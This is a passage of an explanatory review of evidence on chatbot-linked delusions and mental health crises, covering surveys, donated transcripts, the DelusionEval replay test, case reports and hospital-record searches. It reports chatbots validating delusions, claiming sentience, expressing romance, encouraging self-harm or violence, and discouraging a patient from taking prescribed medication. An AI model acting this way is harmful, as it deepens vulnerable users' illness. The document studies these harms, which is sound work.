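A single entry can also cover many people. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Wave of Psychosis and Mental Health Crises* (2025) covers at least 12 hospital admissions and a death. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* covers a study of 54,000 Danish patients. Counting entries gives each of these the same weight as an entry about one person's suicide.

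Even an accurate count of reports would depend on how readily people report, how much they use chatbots, and how often use leads to harm. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors for the US by combining OpenAI's published figures with traffic data. They estimated that conversations in which users sought support over suicide or self-harm rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those with a bad reply rose by two thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million. The estimated share with a bad reply therefore fell from 60% to 33%.

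The totals are probably much too high, because the failure rates come from test conversations that OpenAI chose because they were difficult. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty in their inputs, the pattern of rising use and falling harm per use received a weight of only 59%.

### The 185 Human Line reports

The Human Line Project collected accounts through a form on its website from August 7, 2025 to February 2, 2026, and passed them to King's College London without names or contact details. Hamilton Morrin and colleagues analysed them in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*. They began with 237 responses and removed duplicates, empty forms and accounts with too little detail. That left 95 accounts from people describing their own experience and 90 from others, mostly parents, siblings, children and partners.

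Pairs of clinicians read each account and coded whether it described features such as delusions, lost sleep or a hospital stay, and a third clinician settled disagreements. The clinicians judged delusions to be present in 102 accounts (55%). Of these, 50 also described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. Isolation appeared in 57% of all accounts, relationship breakdown in 33%, hospital admission in 21% and job loss in 17%. Four relatives or friends reported a death by suicide.

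Before the third clinician stepped in, the pairs agreed about delusions in 71% of accounts (kappa 0.52). Agreement was higher on concrete events, such as hospital admission (kappa 0.74), and lower on whether the person had developed a new mental illness (kappa 0.35). Morrin and colleagues suggest that short accounts written afterwards often leave out how firmly the person held a belief or whether they ever tested it. Different readers could therefore reach a noticeably different figure from 102.

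The figure for validation includes only reports that mention it. If a mother writes that her son thought he was a prophet and says nothing about the chatbot's replies, the clinicians can't code validation as present, even if the chatbot often validated his belief. The 55% figure is also not an estimate of how often chatbot use leads to delusions, because everyone in the sample believed that a chatbot had caused harm. People whose conversations went well had no reason to fill in the form.

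The survey includes accounts that news reports leave out. Twelve of the Human Line accounts came from people under 18 writing about themselves, whereas all 1,331 incidents involving children and AI analysed in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) came through a third party such as a journalist, litigant or regulator.

Brisson is one of the study's authors, but the King's researchers did the coding and analysis independently. Morrin and another author have research funding from OpenAI for separate work.

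### What users report and what relatives report

The two groups described quite different things:

| Feature described in the account | By the user (95) | By someone else (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Symptoms still present | 6.3% | 26.7% |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% |
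| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |

Loss of insight means that a person cannot recognise that their beliefs or experiences are part of an illness. Morrin and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. One is that people who have lost insight are less likely to recognise or report their own delusions, so relatives tend to report them instead. The other is that relatives may write mainly about the more severe or conspicuous cases.

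The other rows give some support to each explanation. All eight accounts of recovery were first-person, while relatives more often described ongoing symptoms. This fits the idea that people report their own delusions once they recognize them as delusions. Relatives also described more delusions, which fits the severity explanation. But hospital admission, perhaps the clearest sign of severity in the table, was almost equally common in both groups.

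Some of the 54-point gap may also come from the wording of the survey. The form for relatives asked directly whether the person had isolated themselves, then included isolation again in a list of harms. The form for users may not have prompted them as strongly. Such effects can be large. Relatives rarely mentioned an earlier diagnosis (last row) because their form did not ask about one.

Users and relatives also see different parts of the harm. Relatives are often the people the user has withdrawn from, while a user who talks to a chatbot all evening may not feel isolated. The user has read the chatbot's replies and relatives may not have, which may be why only one relative described the chatbot encouraging harm. A company that accepted reports only from account holders would miss much of the isolation, but it would learn little about what its chatbot wrote from family reports alone. A user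 with no close family or friends may never appear in the relatives' reports.

### Safety signals and the reporting odds ratio

Drug regulators have worked with reports like these for decades. In drug safety, a signal is information suggesting that a product may cause a harm not previously linked to it, or a new aspect of a known harm. The information must be plausible enough to justify checking. In *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) explain how analysts search large databases for possible signals. The analysts look for harms that make up an unusually large share of the reports about one product.

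Suppose a regulator has 1,000 complaints about chatbots:

| | Delusions | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| All other chatbots | 40 | 760 | 800 |

The reporting odds ratio divides the odds that a complaint about X concerns delusions by the same odds for the other chatbots:

reporting odds ratio = (30 / 170) / (40 / 760) = 3.4

A ratio of 1 would mean that delusions are no more common among complaints about X than among the rest. Analysts commonly flag a combination when it has at least three reports and the 95% confidence interval lies entirely above 1. Here the interval runs from about 2.0 to 5.5, so they would flag X and then read the 30 complaints.

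The ratio does not show that X is more dangerous. If X has 10 million users and the other chatbots have 5 million between them, X has 3 delusion complaints per million users and the others have 8. X's ratio is high only because its users complain less about everything else. If X fixed its billing system and received 100 fewer billing complaints, the ratio would rise to 8.1 with no change in the number of delusions.

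Dividing by the number of users would not solve the problem either, unless users of every chatbot were equally likely to report. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore advise against using these ratios to compare the safety of drugs. The FDA, the US drug regulator, has also warned that its database of reports cannot be used to calculate how often a drug reaction occurs.

### ChatGPT's share of the reports

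ChatGPT appears in 126 of the 185 Human Line accounts (68%). The accounts can't yield a useful reporting odds ratio because they all concern harm to mental health, with no ordinary complaints for comparison. A tempting alternative is to compare ChatGPT's share of reports with its share of use.

Mengesha and colleagues cite figures in which ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main generative AI services falls from about 75% to about 60%. For the same amount of traffic, ChatGPT would have about 40% more reports than its rivals if its share were 60%, but about 30% fewer if it were 75%. Whether ChatGPT looks worse than its rivals therefore depends on which month's figures are used. Web traffic is also a crude measure because it doesn't distinguish a request for a recipe from a ten-hour conversation about the nature of reality.

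The survey's recruitment and design could also have raised ChatGPT's share of reports. Brooks and Brisson founded the group after cases involving ChatGPT, so ChatGPT users may have been more likely to recognise themselves in the publicity. The form for relatives had tick-boxes for ChatGPT, Replika, Character.AI and JanitorAI, but anyone reporting Gemini or Claude had to choose "other" and type the name. ChatGPT's share was 58% in users' own accounts and 79% in those from relatives and friends, so a product's share evidently depends on who fills in the form and is not a direct measure of its danger.

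ChatGPT may still be more dangerous than its rivals, or less. Morrin and colleagues suggest only that its prominence may reflect its market share.

### Publicity

News coverage helped James recognise a harm that had already happened. It can also lead people to blame a chatbot for an illness that had another cause. In both cases, reports increase without any change in the chatbot. Drug safety researchers call this notoriety bias.

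The effect can spread to related products. For example, Cutroneo and colleagues say that after the cholesterol drug cerivastatin was withdrawn over muscle damage, reports of the same damage with other statins could rise. Stories about ChatGPT could similarly prompt reports about Gemini or Claude. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events*, a study of antidepressants in young people, notes that people may more readily report striking events such as suicidality than less noticeable ones.

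Suppose chatbots harm 1,000 people a month and 1% of them report it, which gives 10 reports. After a front-page story, 4% report it and the count rises to 40. A year later chatbots harm 2,000 people a month, but journalists have lost interest and only 0.5% report it, so the count is back to 10. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes this pattern in the AI Incident Database, where attention brings in more reports, and then incidents come to seem routine and get less coverage.

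The Human Line survey opened in the same summer that Brooks told his story to the press, so it has no baseline period from before the publicity. This also makes it harder to tell when the reported harms began.

### The case for an early alarm

Reports can still serve their main purpose, which is to give early warning that something may be wrong. Brisson's first ten replies had no denominator and came from people he had sought out, but six deaths or hospital stays were reason enough to investigate. Cutroneo and colleagues note that recent studies have played down the effect of publicity on signal detection. Publicity distorts the number of reports, but examining the cases can correct a false alarm.

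Reports work best for events that are rare, serious and strongly linked to a product, such as torsade de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm that certain drugs can cause. Reports work badly for events with many common causes, such as heart attacks, for which researchers need health records.

Some chatbot harms are easier to recognize from individual reports than others. In the Human Line accounts, the most common theme among people with delusions was that the AI was conscious, which clinicians coded in 47 of the 102 cases. A cluster of people trying to rescue the same chatbot would be hard to overlook. But delusions often borrow from the technology of their time, so the subject of a belief doesn't prove what caused it. Suicide has many causes, so four reported suicides can justify investigating each case but can't show that the rate has gone up.

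These sources also overlap, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be. According to Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health*, Jared Moore's study of 19 people's transcripts drew partly on the Human Line Project. Brooks, who helped found that group, has also appeared in newspapers and sued OpenAI. The survey data reached King's without identifying details, so the researchers can't readily tell whether someone in their sample also appears in a transcript study or a lawsuit.

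Drug safety teams check a signal by reviewing individual cases for duplicates, other causes and a plausible sequence of events. They usually have to rely on what a patient or doctor remembered to write down. When a report concerns a chatbot, the conversation may still exist, and an investigator who obtains it can compare the report with what the chatbot wrote.

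## Full transcripts donated by people who were harmed

Users who report harm can often download the relevant conversations and give them to researchers, who can then trace how a delusion developed from one message to the next.

### Exporting and donating a chat history

ChatGPT users can request a copy of their history from the settings menu. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, the file can take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link expires after 24 hours. An export can't recover deleted chats, so people who delete all their chats out of embarrassment when a delusion collapses can't donate them later.

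The digital rights group CDT (2024) proposed that AI companies build into their products an option to share data with researchers. For now, researchers mostly have to find donors themselves. SPIRALS, a Stanford-based group that studies chatbot harms, asks people on its website to describe a harmful experience and, if they wish, upload transcripts. The group's main study so far is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, March 2026).

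The file format affects what researchers can learn. ChatGPT's export records when each message was sent and which model replied, but a conversation saved as a PDF has no message times, so researchers can't tell whether the user was awake all night. When a user edits a message or asks for a new reply, the export keeps every version of the conversation. Moore and colleagues analysed one version of each conversation and left out hidden system messages, although these can influence what the chatbot writes.

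The researchers used software to find names, email addresses and phone numbers, and replaced them with invented ones. The Human Line Project, whose survey the previous section described, had identifiers removed from its members' logs before the researchers saw them. But a life story can identify someone even without a name, especially if the person has already told it to a newspaper, as some of these donors had.

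Some tools avoid the problem by never collecting the text. Psychonomic Society's *Donate your messaging data without donating your secrets* describes Dona, which processes message histories in the donor's browser and sends researchers only details such as the number and length of messages. From data like this, researchers could learn that a man wrote to a chatbot all night, but not that the chatbot was telling him he was a prophet.

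When a user has died, someone else has to decide whether to donate the transcript. One person in the Stanford study died by suicide while messaging a chatbot, so someone else must have provided that log. A relative who has the user's unlocked laptop may be able to read or copy the chat history, as Sophie Rottenberg's family could. A relative without access to the account may need a lawyer, because OpenAI has a separate legal process for people seeking someone else's data in civil proceedings.

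Data protection law often doesn't cover the dead, so a family's permission may be legally enough, but it is not the user's consent. Rottenberg had kept her conversations from her parents. A family in that position has to weigh what others could learn from the log against the likelihood that the user never wanted anyone to read it.

### The 19 people in the Stanford study

Moore and colleagues collected logs from September 2025 to January 2026 through an online survey, the Human Line Project and referrals from journalists, whose reporting had corroborated some of the events. According to NPR, the support group's moderators had also invited researchers and reporters to contact members who wanted to share their stories. The donors or their families had therefore recognised a harm, kept the evidence and often found others with similar experiences.

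The researchers excluded eight non-English logs, some files they couldn't process, and logs that showed no sign of delusions. That left 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people. One person contributed 121,415 messages (31%) and another 125. Where the file identified the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

Nine of the logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and nine involved discussions of whether the AI was sentient. Many began with ordinary tasks. One user asked for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another started by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a fictional character. A monitoring system that treated an opening request for fiction as a sign that the conversation was harmless, as it should with the invented novelist,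 would have misclassified this user's conversation.

### The 28 codes and their accuracy

The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up a list of behaviours to look for, which they call codes. They started with 53 and narrowed them to 28 in five categories: sycophancy, delusional content, relationships, mental health and harm. Some codes, such as expressing isolation, apply to the user's messages, and others, such as claiming to be sentient, apply to the chatbot's.

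The researchers then gave every message, along with the three before it, to a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The model scored each code from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted a code as present if its score reached a cutoff, usually 7 or 9.

They checked the software on 560 messages. For each of the 28 codes, they took 10 messages the software had marked and 10 at random, and three people labelled each message without seeing the software's label. Cohen's kappa between the software and the majority of the human raters was 0.566. Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure for three raters, was 0.613 among the people. The software therefore agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another, though both levels of agreement were only moderate.

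The random half of the check gives a better idea of how the software affects counts. People marked the code as present in 25 of those 280 messages and the software marked it in 49, so many of the study's percentages are probably too high. Accuracy also varied greatly from code to code:

| Code | Marked by the software | Confirmed by most human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot claims to be sentient | 14 | 13 |
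| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 12 | 11 |
| User expresses delusional thinking | 12 | 8 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 13 | 4 |
| Chatbot facilitates or suggests self-harm | 10 | 3 |
| Chatbot facilitates or suggests violence | 10 | 3 |

### Delusion, sentience and replies to people in crisis

Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of theirs. Both figures are averages across the 19 people, so the person with 125 messages counts as much as the person with 121,415. This averaging most affects the results for behaviours concentrated in a few long logs. Chatbots expressed romantic interest in 9.1% of their messages when averaged by person, but in more than a fifth of all chatbot messages.

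The sentience figure is among the more reliable ones, because people confirmed nearly all the messages they checked. The study also found that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of messages. That figure is much less reliable, because people confirmed only 4 of the 13 messages they checked and often disagreed with one another.

With thousands of messages per person, a few errors can also change how many people appear to have shown a behaviour. The paper reports that 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot in one place and 15 in another. The lower figure matches the number of users with at least five such messages, so the higher one probably includes people with only one or two, any of which might have been counted by mistake.

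The researchers checked suicidal and violent statements more carefully, with two of them reading every message the software had marked. They confirmed that 69 of 81 marked messages expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm and that 82 of 133 expressed thoughts of violence against others. They did not read all the unmarked messages, so these are minimum counts. Only three people wrote five or more of the suicidal messages, and only two wrote five or more of the violent ones.

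After suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of cases, or about seven messages. After violent messages, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. One passage of the paper gives the encouragement rate as 17%, but Moore and colleagues repeat the higher figure in their summary, and the lower one may be a mix-up with the discouragement rate.

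People checked the users' messages behind these percentages but not all of the replies. When the software labeled a reply as encouraging harm, it was right in only 3 of 10 checks. These labels may be more accurate just after a violent statement, where real encouragement is more likely, but nobody has measured that. Some cases are clear without statistics, such as that of a user who wanted to kill employees of an AI company for supposedly killing his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then take revenge if he still wanted to.

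### Affection and longer conversations

Messages in which either side expressed romantic interest were followed by conversations that lasted more than twice as long, on average, as those after other messages. Moore and colleagues estimated this with a regression for each code:

log(messages remaining) = a + b × (code present) + c × (fraction of the conversation completed)

The number b measures how much longer conversations continue after a message with the code than after a message without it at the same relative position. It would be positive if affection kept people talking, but also if long conversations gave affection more time to develop, or if loneliness led people both to declare love and to talk for hours.

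Suppose a woman has a 10-message conversation about a recipe and a 200-message conversation about her divorce, in which the chatbot says it loves her. Halfway through, the first has 5 messages left and the second has 100. The regression would associate affection with 20 times as many remaining messages, even if she would have talked about her divorce just as long without the chatbot's affection. Comparing only conversations by the same person wouldn't solve this, because she might want a recipe one evening and to talk about her divorce the next.

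Moore and colleagues acknowledge that affection could promote heavy use or result from it. A company could learn more by randomly assigning some ordinary users to a version of the chatbot that doesn't express affection, then comparing how long they and other users talk. This trial would not require anyone to encourage a delusion.

### What choosing harmed users can show

The researchers looked for people with delusions, so finding them in all 19 doesn't show how common delusions are among chatbot users in general. The 15.5% is a rate within these logs, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's weekly estimates or with the rates that Sharma and colleagues found for Claude. The study also has no comparison group of unharmed users. If chatbots flatter everyone who talks to them for long enough, flattery may be common in these logs even if it didn't make these people ill.

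Collecting transcripts from people who were harmed is still a good way to learn what happens in these conversations. Even one transcript can prove that a particular failure is possible. Researchers can see whether the chatbot or the user first raised an idea, how the other responded, and whether the chatbot dismissed contrary evidence. They can then propose explanations for the harm and design tests of them.

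A control group of people who use chatbots just as heavily, but came to no harm, would show which features are more common in harmed users' logs. Suppose researchers collect 100 logs from each group and find that the chatbot often claims to be sentient in 80 of the harmed users' logs. If it also does so in 78 of the unharmed users' logs, such claims are a poor warning sign. If it does so in only 20, the odds ratio is (80/20) / (20/80), or 16. If the harm is rare and the donors in both groups are representative, the harm would then be about 16 times as common among heavy users whose chatbots often claim to be sentient as among other heavy users.

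The same control group would show how often the 28 codes appear in harmless conversations. Moore and colleagues warn that their codes describe delusional conversations and are not a way to identify them.

However, if affectionate replies harm people by keeping them online all night, matching people by how much they use chatbots will hide part of that effect. Researchers would therefore also want a comparison group of typical users.

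Finding suitable controls would also be difficult. The University of Sydney is collecting donated chats from ordinary users of generative AI, but people who volunteer because they are curious may differ in many ways from people who volunteer because they were hurt. Researchers can't confirm from a chat log that its owner is well. Medical records could help, and one planned study would link them to chat logs.

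### Interviews with users

Interviews can provide some of the information missing from the logs. *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people from an online community, which lasted 60 to 90 minutes each and began in November 2025. The researchers had interviewed 15 people by April 2026, but the published findings cover the first nine.

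Participants often began with practical or creative work and moved on to emotional support, role-play or intensive collaboration. The project's summary, *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), describes a recurring pattern in which the user and the chatbot developed a complex theory together while the chatbot offered strong validation. Some participants contacted outsiders or pursued patents. They also described losing sleep and money and straining relationships, for example by rejecting relatives' concerns. A transcript would reliably record little of this harm.

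One participant said the chatbot had planted "seeds of grandiosity". Another said they had most wanted discovery, visibility and validation. These remarks suggest how the chatbot's replies might fit the user's needs, but the participants made them after their beliefs had broken down. Members of a support group may also have come to describe their experiences in similar terms.

Many of the interviewees had donated transcripts to Moore and colleagues, who report that the interviews and transcripts corroborate each other. This agreement makes individual accounts more credible, but the interviews add few new people to the evidence.

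### How delusions persist in a conversation

To study who keeps a delusion going, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, applied a statistical model to the same 19 people's logs. They used the earlier study's labels for whether each message endorsed a delusion. The model treats every delusional message as a push that makes later delusional messages more likely and then fades. For a user's message:

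log-odds of delusion = baseline + remaining push from the chatbot's messages + remaining push from the user's own messages

A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages, so there are four pathways. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. Each effect fades at its own rate, and a half-life of one turn means half of the effect is gone by that speaker's next turn.

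| Pathway | Strength of one push | Half-life in turns | Average combined push |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message affected the chatbot strongly, but the effect disappeared almost at once. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer, and after about two turns it exceeded the user's effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's effect on itself was the largest on average, because each influence faded slowly and the next often began before the previous one had ended. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps the delusion going after the user starts it.

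They also fitted a version of the model without the chatbot-to-user pathway. This version represents the view that the chatbot merely echoes the user. It predicted the messages significantly less well, but with 390,447 messages, even a small dependence between the two sides would be statistically significant.

Better prediction doesn't prove that the chatbot's replies changed anyone's mind. Suppose a user switches from discussing recipes to a theory that his dreams predict the future, and he and the chatbot discuss it for an hour. The chatbot's messages will help predict his because they share a subject, even if he would have kept believing the theory whatever the chatbot wrote. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured factors like this could distort the model's results.

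The labels are another possible source of error. The software labeled each message using the three previous messages as context, so a delusional reply from the chatbot might have made it more likely to label an ambiguous "yes, exactly" from the user as delusional. That would make the chatbot appear to influence the user. Mehta and colleagues treat the labels as free of error, so their confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty.

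The finding that chatbots influence themselves is easier to accept as causal, because a language model generates each reply from text that includes its earlier replies. It is also easier to test, since researchers can change that text and see how the model responds without involving a distressed person. If the finding is right, developers should check whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply as well as whether it avoids giving one.

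### Replaying real conversations to other models

In *DelusionEval* (August 2026), Moore, Mock and colleagues turned the logs into such a test. They selected 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of the donors, most of them close to the 20-message maximum. At each of the user's messages, they gave the model under test the original conversation up to that point and recorded its reply. They then returned to the original conversation for the next message, so the model's replies never changed what came later.

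Another language model, GPT-5.1, scored the replies on 16 of the earlier study's codes. The table shows how often replies contained two kinds of behaviour:

| Source of the replies | Delusional content | Romantic or other close-relationship language |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86.2% | 67.0% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18.0% | 11.8% |
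| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% | 7.1% |

The original conversations are a misleading baseline for measuring OpenAI's progress. The researchers chose these excerpts because the chatbot had behaved badly in them, so even the same model would tend to look better on a second attempt. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet it produced far less delusional content when run again. ChatGPT's memory and standing instructions, which the test lacks, might also have made the originals worse. The fall from 50.3% for GPT-4o to 15.6% for GPT-5.4 is a fairer measure.

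That progress was uneven. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, had a rate of 32.3%. Among Anthropic's models, the large Claude Opus 4.7 used relationship language in 27.0% of replies, about twice the rate of the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Letting a model reason longer before replying made little difference. In its reasoning for one reply, a Qwen model from Alibaba treated the user's talk of AI sentience as a story in which the model could be "alive".

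Low rates of delusional content did not guarantee a good response to a crisis. The smaller Qwen model had one of the lowest rates but discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0% of the replies scored for it, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

The researchers also lengthened the history before some of the stretches. When they added 350 more messages from the original conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. For GPT-5.4, every 100 extra messages raised delusional content by about 4 percentage points, even after accounting for how often the chatbot had already shown the same behaviour. Because the researchers set the length themselves, this is stronger evidence of causation than the regression on affection. It also fits OpenAI's admission that safety training can weaken in long conversations. Tests limited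 to 20 messages may therefore understate the problem.

A replay can't show how a user would have responded to a better answer, or whether the conversation would have gone that far with a newer model. Some of the invented names included professional titles that look odd in a casual chat, so a model might also recognise that it is being tested. The published kappa of 0.566 comes from the earlier study, in which Gemini did the labelling, so it doesn't show how well GPT-5.1's labels agree with people's.

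Even so, the test uses messages from people who were harmed. The Center for Humane Technology notes that many other tests have a language model play the user. Stanford offers the short extracts to other researchers under its *DelusionEval Controlled Data Use Agreement* (2026), which prohibits any attempt to identify the donors. The longer histories remain private because the team could not reliably remove identifying details from them.

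## Case reports and health records

A transcript rarely shows whether the user had a fever, took drugs or had a family history of mania. Doctors can find out by examining the patient and talking to relatives, and they publish striking cases individually as case reports. Researchers can also search the clinical notes of thousands of patients for mentions of chatbots.

### What a single case can show

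One of the best-documented patients is the 26-year-old woman mentioned earlier, who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) drew on her chat logs and medical history in *You’re Not Crazy*. She worked in medicine and understood how language models work. She was taking an antidepressant and a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

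She began using GPT-4o after being on call had left her 36 hours short of sleep, partly to find out whether her brother, a software engineer, had left behind an AI version of himself. She pressed it for more information through another sleepless night. ChatGPT warned that it could never replace her brother, but it also listed traces of his life online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. It assured her that she was not crazy. Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her.

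The patient's doctors could establish from her chat logs that she had raised the idea of a digital brother and that ChatGPT had both cautioned and encouraged her. A patient recalling the night might have left out the caution or the encouragement. But the logs aren't enough to determine how much the chatbot contributed to her illness.

Doctors sometimes test whether a drug caused a reaction by stopping it and then seeing whether the reaction returns when the patient takes it again. This works only if little else changes. In this case, the hospital stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and gave antipsychotics, and her delusions resolved. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and antidepressant. She went back to long conversations with ChatGPT, lost sleep while travelling by air, and relapsed three months after the first episode. The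 stimulant, the lost sleep and the chatbot were present both times, so the relapse doesn't show which of them contributed. By then ChatGPT was running GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Either the newer model could still reinforce her delusion, or she could relapse without much reinforcement from it.

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a patient whose illness had fewer other possible causes. He was in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, and his doctors found no drug use or physical illness. He began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis, then for personal advice. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could protect Europe from the US tariffs of April 2025 by predicting the stock market.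 ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians. Seven months after leaving hospital he had no symptoms and was working full time.

Munkholm and Østergaard conclude that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The case makes drugs, physical illness and an existing disorder less likely explanations, but mania often first appears in early adulthood, whether or not the person uses a chatbot. Some of the intense use during those eight weeks could also have been an early symptom of mania.

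A chatbot can also interfere with treatment for an illness it probably didn't cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and who slept about five hours in six nights. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause. But he was still consulting ChatGPT at the hospital, where it played down the possibility of mania and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed. He refused the medication and said the chatbot's advice had influenced him.

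People with mania often refuse medication without any encouragement, so the man might have refused it anyway. Still, the transcript and the medical record together link a particular reply to a particular decision, which neither could do alone. He had supplied only one conversation, though, so Shah and Morrin could not check whether he had told ChatGPT in another chat to be supportive.

Doctors sometimes learn about a patient's chatbot use only by luck. In *Digital Echo Chambers*, Aquilina (2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London emergency department with grandiose delusions and hallucinations. She also had a cold, a low fever, fluctuating confusion and total insomnia, all of which could suggest a physical cause. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. Its replies had suggested that she had supernatural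 powers. If her parents hadn't checked the phone, her medical record might have listed her symptoms without mentioning the chatbot.

Doctors also choose which patients to write about. A doctor who treats a psychotic patient and finds nothing remarkable in the chat log has little reason to publish the case. Case reports can therefore show how an illness unfolded in several people, but not how often chatbots are involved.

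### Searching thousands of patients' notes

Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard looked for cases that nobody had chosen for publication by searching the records of the psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region, which serve about 1.4 million people. They scanned more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings suggested by ChatGPT (Petrova, *AI and mental health*, 2026).

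The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently, discussed their disagreements, and decided that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 patients. Eleven of these cases involved worsened delusions, six suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five eating disorders. The others included mania and compulsive use by people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A mention of a chatbot in a psychiatric note does not by itself indicate harm, since another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that might help, such as understanding their symptoms or easing loneliness, and 20 had used them for practical tasks.

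In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) looked only for psychosis. They selected notes containing AI-related keywords from patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, and kept those of patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. Two raters read the notes and discarded accidental keyword matches. Of 215,712 patients, 73 remained, and the raters classed 28 of them as having AI psychosis, defined in the study as chatbot use that worsened psychosis.

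| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Patients searched | Nearly 54,000 | 215,712 |
| Patients with matching notes | 126, with any diagnosis | 73, all with a psychotic disorder |
| Cases | 38 with potential harm, including 11 with worsened delusions | 28 with AI psychosis |
| Cases as a share of patients searched | 0.07% (0.02% for delusions) | 0.013% |

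The Vanderbilt rate is calculated over 215,712 patients, including people who came for anxiety or depression, but only patients with a psychotic disorder could be counted as cases. If 5% of the 215,712 had a psychotic disorder, the rate among that 5% would be 0.26%, twenty times as high. Bergson and colleagues write that their rate converges with OpenAI's weekly figures, but OpenAI counted users and messages, not patients.

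The choice of hospital may also have affected the result. Psychiatric News reports that Vanderbilt's clinicians searched their records after seeing a rise in patients with AI-related delusions. A hospital whose staff had noticed no such patients would have had less reason to look. Vanderbilt may have had more cases than most hospitals, or its staff may have recorded them more carefully.

### First episodes and the comparison groups

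Bergson and colleagues divided the 73 patients into three groups:

| Group | What the notes describe | Patients | Median age | In a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis | Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 28 | 27.5 | 17 (61%) |
| AI-related psychotic content | A delusion involving AI, without documented chatbot use | 28 | 36.5 | 8 (29%) |
| Neutral | Ordinary use, such as looking for recipes | 17 | 29 | 3 (18%) |

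The second group separates delusions about AI from the effects of using it. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that people have built new technologies into their delusions for over a century, and that reports in the internet era have involved websites, satellites and messaging apps. Someone who thinks an AI is controlling his thoughts may never have used a chatbot, but some patients in this group may have used one without anyone recording it. If chatbots had worsened psychosis in all 28 patients in the group, the number of cases would double.

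First episodes were significantly more common in the AI psychosis group than in either other group. Julia Sheffield, who co-wrote the study, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them, which makes them vulnerable to a chatbot that always offers an answer.

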